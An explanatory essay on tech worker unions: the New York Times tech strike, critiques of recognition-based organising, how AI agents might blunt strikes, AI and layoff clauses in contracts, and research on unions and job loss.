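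The website had no major outages. The union said that the paper's election "needle", a live forecast of the result, did not run on election night, that apps loaded slowly and that emails contained "hundreds of thousands of broken links" (TheWrap's *New York Times Tech Workers End Strike Without Deal* (2024)). But MediaPost's *'The New York Times' Tech Workers End Strike Without A Contract* reports that the national needle did run, and that the union was complaining about a missing state-level version. Benjamin Harnett, an engineer and union steward, argued that the strike had also affected targeted advertising and subscriber recruitment, which readers would not have noticed.

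The union estimated that about 400 people kept the technology running during the election. They included many contractors and roughly 100 of its own members who worked during the strike. Management had also prepared for the strike, and most of the software readers used that night already existed.

Management told staff that the strike had cost each participant 2.3% of a year's wages, or more than $3,500 on average. If around 600 people took part, the company saved about $2 million in wages, though it may have spent some of that on contractors. Its executives said the two sides were as far apart as before.

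A month later they had a three-year deal, and 93% of voters approved it on 19 December. According to the NewsGuild, it included the just-cause rule and, for the first time, guaranteed raises of up to 8.25% over the three years, with the largest going to the lowest paid. TheWrap's *New York Times Tech Guild Reaches Tentative 3-Year Deal* reports that the deal also included extra pay for on-call work. The union also lists protections on layoffs and generative AI among its gains.

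The strike therefore did little to disrupt the election coverage, but it may still have helped to win the contract. Talks had gone on for more than two years without a result, then ended within weeks of the strike. Bargaining had also sped up after the strike vote, which suggests that the threat mattered too. The timing could also fit with management having been ready to settle anyway.

The contract has since given members a way to challenge AI monitoring. In May 2026 the union filed two grievances accusing the Times of using AI programs to monitor members' performance and of failing to notify the union (NewsGuild of New York, *NewsGuild of NY, Tech Guild take legal action*, 2026). It also filed an unfair labor practice charge because management had not answered three requests for information on its past, present and planned use of AI. Harnett compared the monitoring to setting journalists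 an arbitrary quota of stories. Times staff can take their complaint to an arbitrator, whereas Meta's employees had to rely on a petition when they objected to similar monitoring.

### Whether the usual union campaign suits software companies

JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, two experienced organisers, see the Times strike as evidence of a wider problem. Their book *Against Tech Oligarchy* (2026) criticises what they call the "recognition playbook", in which workers build a majority, win recognition and only then bargain for improvements.

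Tan and Redwine had used this approach at Twitter in 2022. Jacobin reports that employees who called themselves the Starlings quietly recorded which coworkers supported a union. Elon Musk then bought the company, and the first round of layoffs cut half the workforce. Redwine said at a launch event for the book that the cuts eventually reached 80%, and that Musk froze the code base when he heard staff were planning a strike (Engelberg Center's *Book Event*). After the layoffs, the two organisers tried the same approach elsewhere, but it kept failing.

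Tan explained the reasoning in an interview with the labour writer Eric Blanc, *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?* (2026). Organisers usually assume that workers know in advance how a strike would hurt their employer. A factory strike stops production, but a programmer's work on a given day may be worth nothing or a fortune, depending on events the programmer does not control. Many engineers also work on products that will earn money only later, so a strike does little to reduce current profits. Tan said that the Times staff had chosen the best possible day to strike and had strong support, yet nothing major broke.

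Redwine also objects that cloud computing companies have hundreds of thousands of employees, and thinks winning recognition at one would take a decade or more. The two organisers would rather workers find out which teams at their own company have immediate power, and they see minority unions as the realistic way to organise at the largest employers.

The University of California, the Wikimedia Foundation and Microsoft's game studios all have recognised unions, so organising can succeed. But the University of California is a public employer, Wikimedia had only 213 eligible voters, and Microsoft had promised to stay neutral. None of these cases shows that engineers could win recognition across a huge private company that opposed them.

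Their argument is weaker on what happens after a union is recognised. Employees at Google and Meta won concessions through petitions, but either company can withdraw them. Unions at the Times and Blizzard won recognition and bargained contracts, with terms that an arbitrator can enforce. Kickstarter's union, which Redwine helped to found, used its bargaining rights to improve severance when layoffs came. Recognition can be worth having even if a strike would not take the website down.

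A long strike is also hard for employees to afford. When Kickstarter's staff later went on strike, management agreed to their request to keep paying for their health insurance for another month. Scheiber's *Despite Crackdown on Activism, Tech Employees Are Still Picking Fights* points out that few employers would do that.

Redwine told Blanc that organising declined after about 2022 and was perhaps at its lowest in 2024 and early 2025, when the job market had turned against workers. New campaigns have since appeared, mostly about AI. Redwine said tech workers no longer need persuading that they are workers, but they are less willing to take the risk of organising. This is one organiser's impression, but it fits the experiments in which a worse job market slightly reduced support for unions.

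### How AI changes the force of a strike

A simple calculation shows why a strike at a software company can seem to achieve nothing. The employer's daily loss is roughly:

(chance of a serious fault × extra hours needed to repair it × income lost per hour) + cost of delayed work − wages saved

Suppose a website earns $100,000 an hour and has a 5% chance of a serious fault on any day. If a strike adds ten hours to each repair, it raises the expected loss from faults by $50,000 a day. But if 600 strikers each earn $600 a day, the company saves $360,000 a day in wages. The strike costs the company money overall only if delays to other work cost more than $310,000 a day.

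At this rate of faults, there is about a one-in-three chance that something serious will break during an eight-day strike. If nothing does, management can say afterwards that the strike had no effect. Managers can reduce this risk by freezing the code, since many faults come from recent changes, but a freeze also delays new features.

AI agents could weaken a strike. If they cut the extra repair time from ten hours to two, the expected loss from faults falls to $10,000 a day. They could also help managers and contractors keep developing the product, which would reduce the cost of delay. AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, so a walkout there would not stop programming the way a printers' strike stopped newspapers.

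AI agents still need people who know what to ask for and can tell when the result is wrong. An agent may quickly repair a common fault but be of little use in an unfamiliar failure that involves several systems, especially if the engineers who understand those systems are on strike. A company that has used AI to cut a team from 50 engineers to five may also find each of the five harder to replace, so those five could do more damage by stopping work than all 50 could have before. But it would also cost the company less to buy off five engineers with raises.

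Researchers at AI laboratories may have the most power. Tan's point about future products matters less there, because investors value a laboratory largely for models it has not yet built. A delay of a few weeks could let a competitor get ahead. These researchers are scarce, and contractors cannot easily replace them. The researchers can also threaten to resign, which may worry a laboratory more than a short strike.

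This pressure would help the engineers most likely to lose their jobs only if on-call engineers and senior researchers were willing to strike for colleagues whose work an agent can do. Emergency staff helped keep Kakao's service running during its strike, but no strike has yet clearly tested how far AI agents could replace engineers who walk out.

### What AI and layoff clauses would stop

Journalists have more experience negotiating over AI than engineers do. The NewsGuild has between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions, its president told Axios. At Politico, managers introduced AI reporting tools without the union's permission, and the tools proved inaccurate. The union took the dispute to arbitration, and management dismantled the tools. A union can therefore enforce an AI clause, though this dispute was over the newsroom's use of AI rather than layoffs.

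Contract clauses that ban specific uses of AI can leave some workers unprotected. The Seattle Times has agreed that AI will not interview sources or write stories, but its union says that copy editors and photographers have no such protection. Staff picketed in September 2026 to demand that AI replace nobody in the newsroom (Kaste, 2026, *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI, calling for job protections*). Similarly, a ban on AI deploying code without human approval might protect engineers who review code, but not those who write or test it.

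Journalism job cuts have continued despite these contracts. In November 2026 the newspaper company McClatchy cut 90 journalism jobs and vowed to replace them with AI, according to a summary in the Hillman Foundation's *Sidney's Picks* (2026). It is unclear how many of those jobs a union contract covered. The NewsGuild had already made AI central to its contract campaign at McClatchy's paper in Tacoma, where an AI tool had rewritten a reporter's feature and removed the byline (Phillips, in *WHAT WE'RE READING*).

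The contract at ZeniMax has broader terms. Axios reports that AI must support workers, not replace them, and that management must notify the union and negotiate before it introduces new AI tools. To use the first rule against layoffs, the union would probably have to show that AI was the reason for them. A company with such a contract therefore has a good reason to blame its budget instead.

Blizzard's contracts of September 2026 deal more directly with layoffs. Labor Notes' *Video Game Workers Win First Contract at Microsoft-Owned Blizzard* (2026) reports severance of at least four weeks' pay, plus one week for every six months of service, up to 39 weeks. Someone with ten years at the company would get 24 weeks, compared with 14 under the plan that Oracle's workers described. Before laying off a union member, Blizzard must dismiss any contractor hired in the past year to do a similar job.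 It may not replace that member with a contractor for a year after the layoff. If Microsoft sells the unionised teams, the buyer must honour the contract.

The table applies these terms to a software company that wants to cut 200 of its 1,000 engineers and give their work to AI agents.

| Contract term | What it could stop | What it would not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and bargaining before new AI tools | A sudden switch to AI agents | Cuts made with tools already in use, or after talks fail |
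| AI must not replace workers | Cuts that the company openly bases on AI | Cuts that it can credibly attribute to something else |
| Ban on particular uses of AI | AI taking over the listed tasks | Cuts in jobs that do other tasks |
| Just cause | Dismissing individuals on a pretext | A genuine reduction in staff |
| Contractors go first | Laying off staff while keeping recent contractors in similar jobs | Cuts once those contractors have left |
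| Right to recall | Giving a reopened job to an outsider | The permanent loss of a job |
| Severance formula | Leaving people with little or no pay | The layoff itself |

Severance does little to deter permanent cuts. If the 200 engineers earn $150,000 a year and have five years' service each, Blizzard's formula gives each of them 14 weeks' pay, or about $8 million in total. The company would save that much in salaries in 14 weeks, before counting the cost of the agents. Severance helps engineers while they look for work, but few companies would cancel a large AI programme to avoid paying it.

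Recall rights are worth more when an employer has overestimated AI. When Klarna resumed hiring for customer service, a contract like Blizzard's would have given any qualified staff laid off in the previous 14 months a claim to the jobs. They are worth little to an engineer whose work AI agents do well.

Requiring a company to lay off contractors first could save more employees' jobs if it uses many contractors. Equitable Growth's *Research shows unions dampen support for right-wing populism* describes how one German telecommunications union applied the same idea to automation, negotiating an agreement that automation must reduce subcontracting before it affects employees. The agreement protects union members partly at the expense of contractors, who may be doing the same work on worse terms.

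None of these clauses would guarantee the 200 engineers their jobs. The strongest would require the company to negotiate before acting, as the University of California's contract limits layoffs that management decides on alone. The clauses can make replacement slower or less profitable, as the Writers Guild's rules on scripts can. A guarantee like the one New York's printers won in 1974 would take much more pressure than engineers have yet applied.

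### Whether unions reduce job loss

*Firms and Layoffs*, a working paper published by the US Census Bureau, examined layoff rates using a 1997 survey of employers. It controlled for workplace size, product demand and the local job market, among other factors.

Unionisation generally made no significant difference to layoff rates. It was associated with lower rates outside manufacturing, and also in industries whose major union contracts had moderate job-security provisions. Earlier studies had found more layoffs where there were unions. The results give some support to the idea that layoff clauses work, and software is outside manufacturing. But unionised workplaces may have differed in ways the survey did not measure, and the data are almost 30 years old.

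Equitable Growth, a research organisation concerned with inequality, cites a study finding that union members are better protected against threats from AI than other workers. It also cites a national survey by the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, which found that in 2024 a significant share of union workers had contracts with at least one provision on AI management or surveillance. These provisions were not concentrated in the sectors most exposed to surveillance technology. The survey findings describe what contracts contain and do not show that the workers were less likely to lose their jobs.

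A union could also put jobs at risk if the employer moves work elsewhere to avoid it. *Unionization, Employer Opposition, and Establishment Closure* (Wang and Young, 2024) studies about 27,000 US union elections between 1981 and 2005. It compares workplaces where the union won with those where it lost, excluding votes more than 30 percentage points from an even split. Employment in the two groups had followed similar trends for up to ten years before the elections, so later differences are more likely to have resulted from the union's victory.

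A union win reduced a workplace's chance of surviving the next five years by four percentage points, from a baseline of 82%. The overall effect came from manufacturing and other industrial sectors. In manufacturing, the reduction reached eight points after ten years. In services, the reduction was small and sometimes statistically insignificant.

Employers evidently moved some production away from factories where a union won. Among manufacturers with several sites, a union win reduced a factory's ten-year survival rate by 12 percentage points, compared with three points among manufacturers with only one site. When a union won at one site, the company's other sites in the same industry also grew faster, although this difference was no longer significant five years after the vote. The closures do not seem to have happened mainly because unions made factories unprofitable, since union wins affected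 more and less productive factories similarly.

The small effect in services may not extend to software, although software is also a service. The service workers in the study included hospital staff, shop workers and janitors, whose employers need them near patients, customers or buildings. Programming is easier to move, as HCL's alleged transfer of work to Poland suggests, so a large software company with offices in several countries may be more like a manufacturer with several factories. Wang and Young did not test this, and their data end long before employers could give programming to AI agents.

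The most recent comparison looks at young workers in industries exposed to AI. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used US government data to compare people aged 22 to 24 with people aged 35 to 44. They calculated:

(change in young workers' employment in exposed industries − change in other industries) − (the same difference for older workers)

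These figures are in logarithms, which are close to percentages for small changes. In 21 states with long records, young workers' employment fell by 0.143 in exposed industries and rose by 0.082 elsewhere, a gap of −0.225. The gap for older workers was −0.047. Young workers therefore did worse than older ones by 0.178, or about 16%.

Meng and Chen then divided a larger national sample by how common union membership had been before the change. Young workers' relative decline was larger where membership was above the median, at roughly 20% (0.227), than where it was below, at roughly 15% (0.163).

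This does not show that unions destroyed young people's jobs, because the measure compares young workers with older ones. It would also show a larger decline if unions had only saved more older workers' jobs. The median membership rate was only 4.9%, and the more unionised group may have differed in other ways. Meng and Chen chose this comparison after seeing their main results, and describe it as exploratory. They also found similar patterns after earlier recessions, so they could not attribute the decline in young workers' employment to AI.

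The result is still a plausible warning that layoff protection can make it harder for young people to get hired. Union contracts protect people who already have jobs, and often favour those with long service. Recall rights and severance don't help a young programmer who hasn't been hired yet. An employer that cannot easily dismiss its existing staff can reduce its workforce by hiring fewer graduates, as European manufacturers did when they installed robots.
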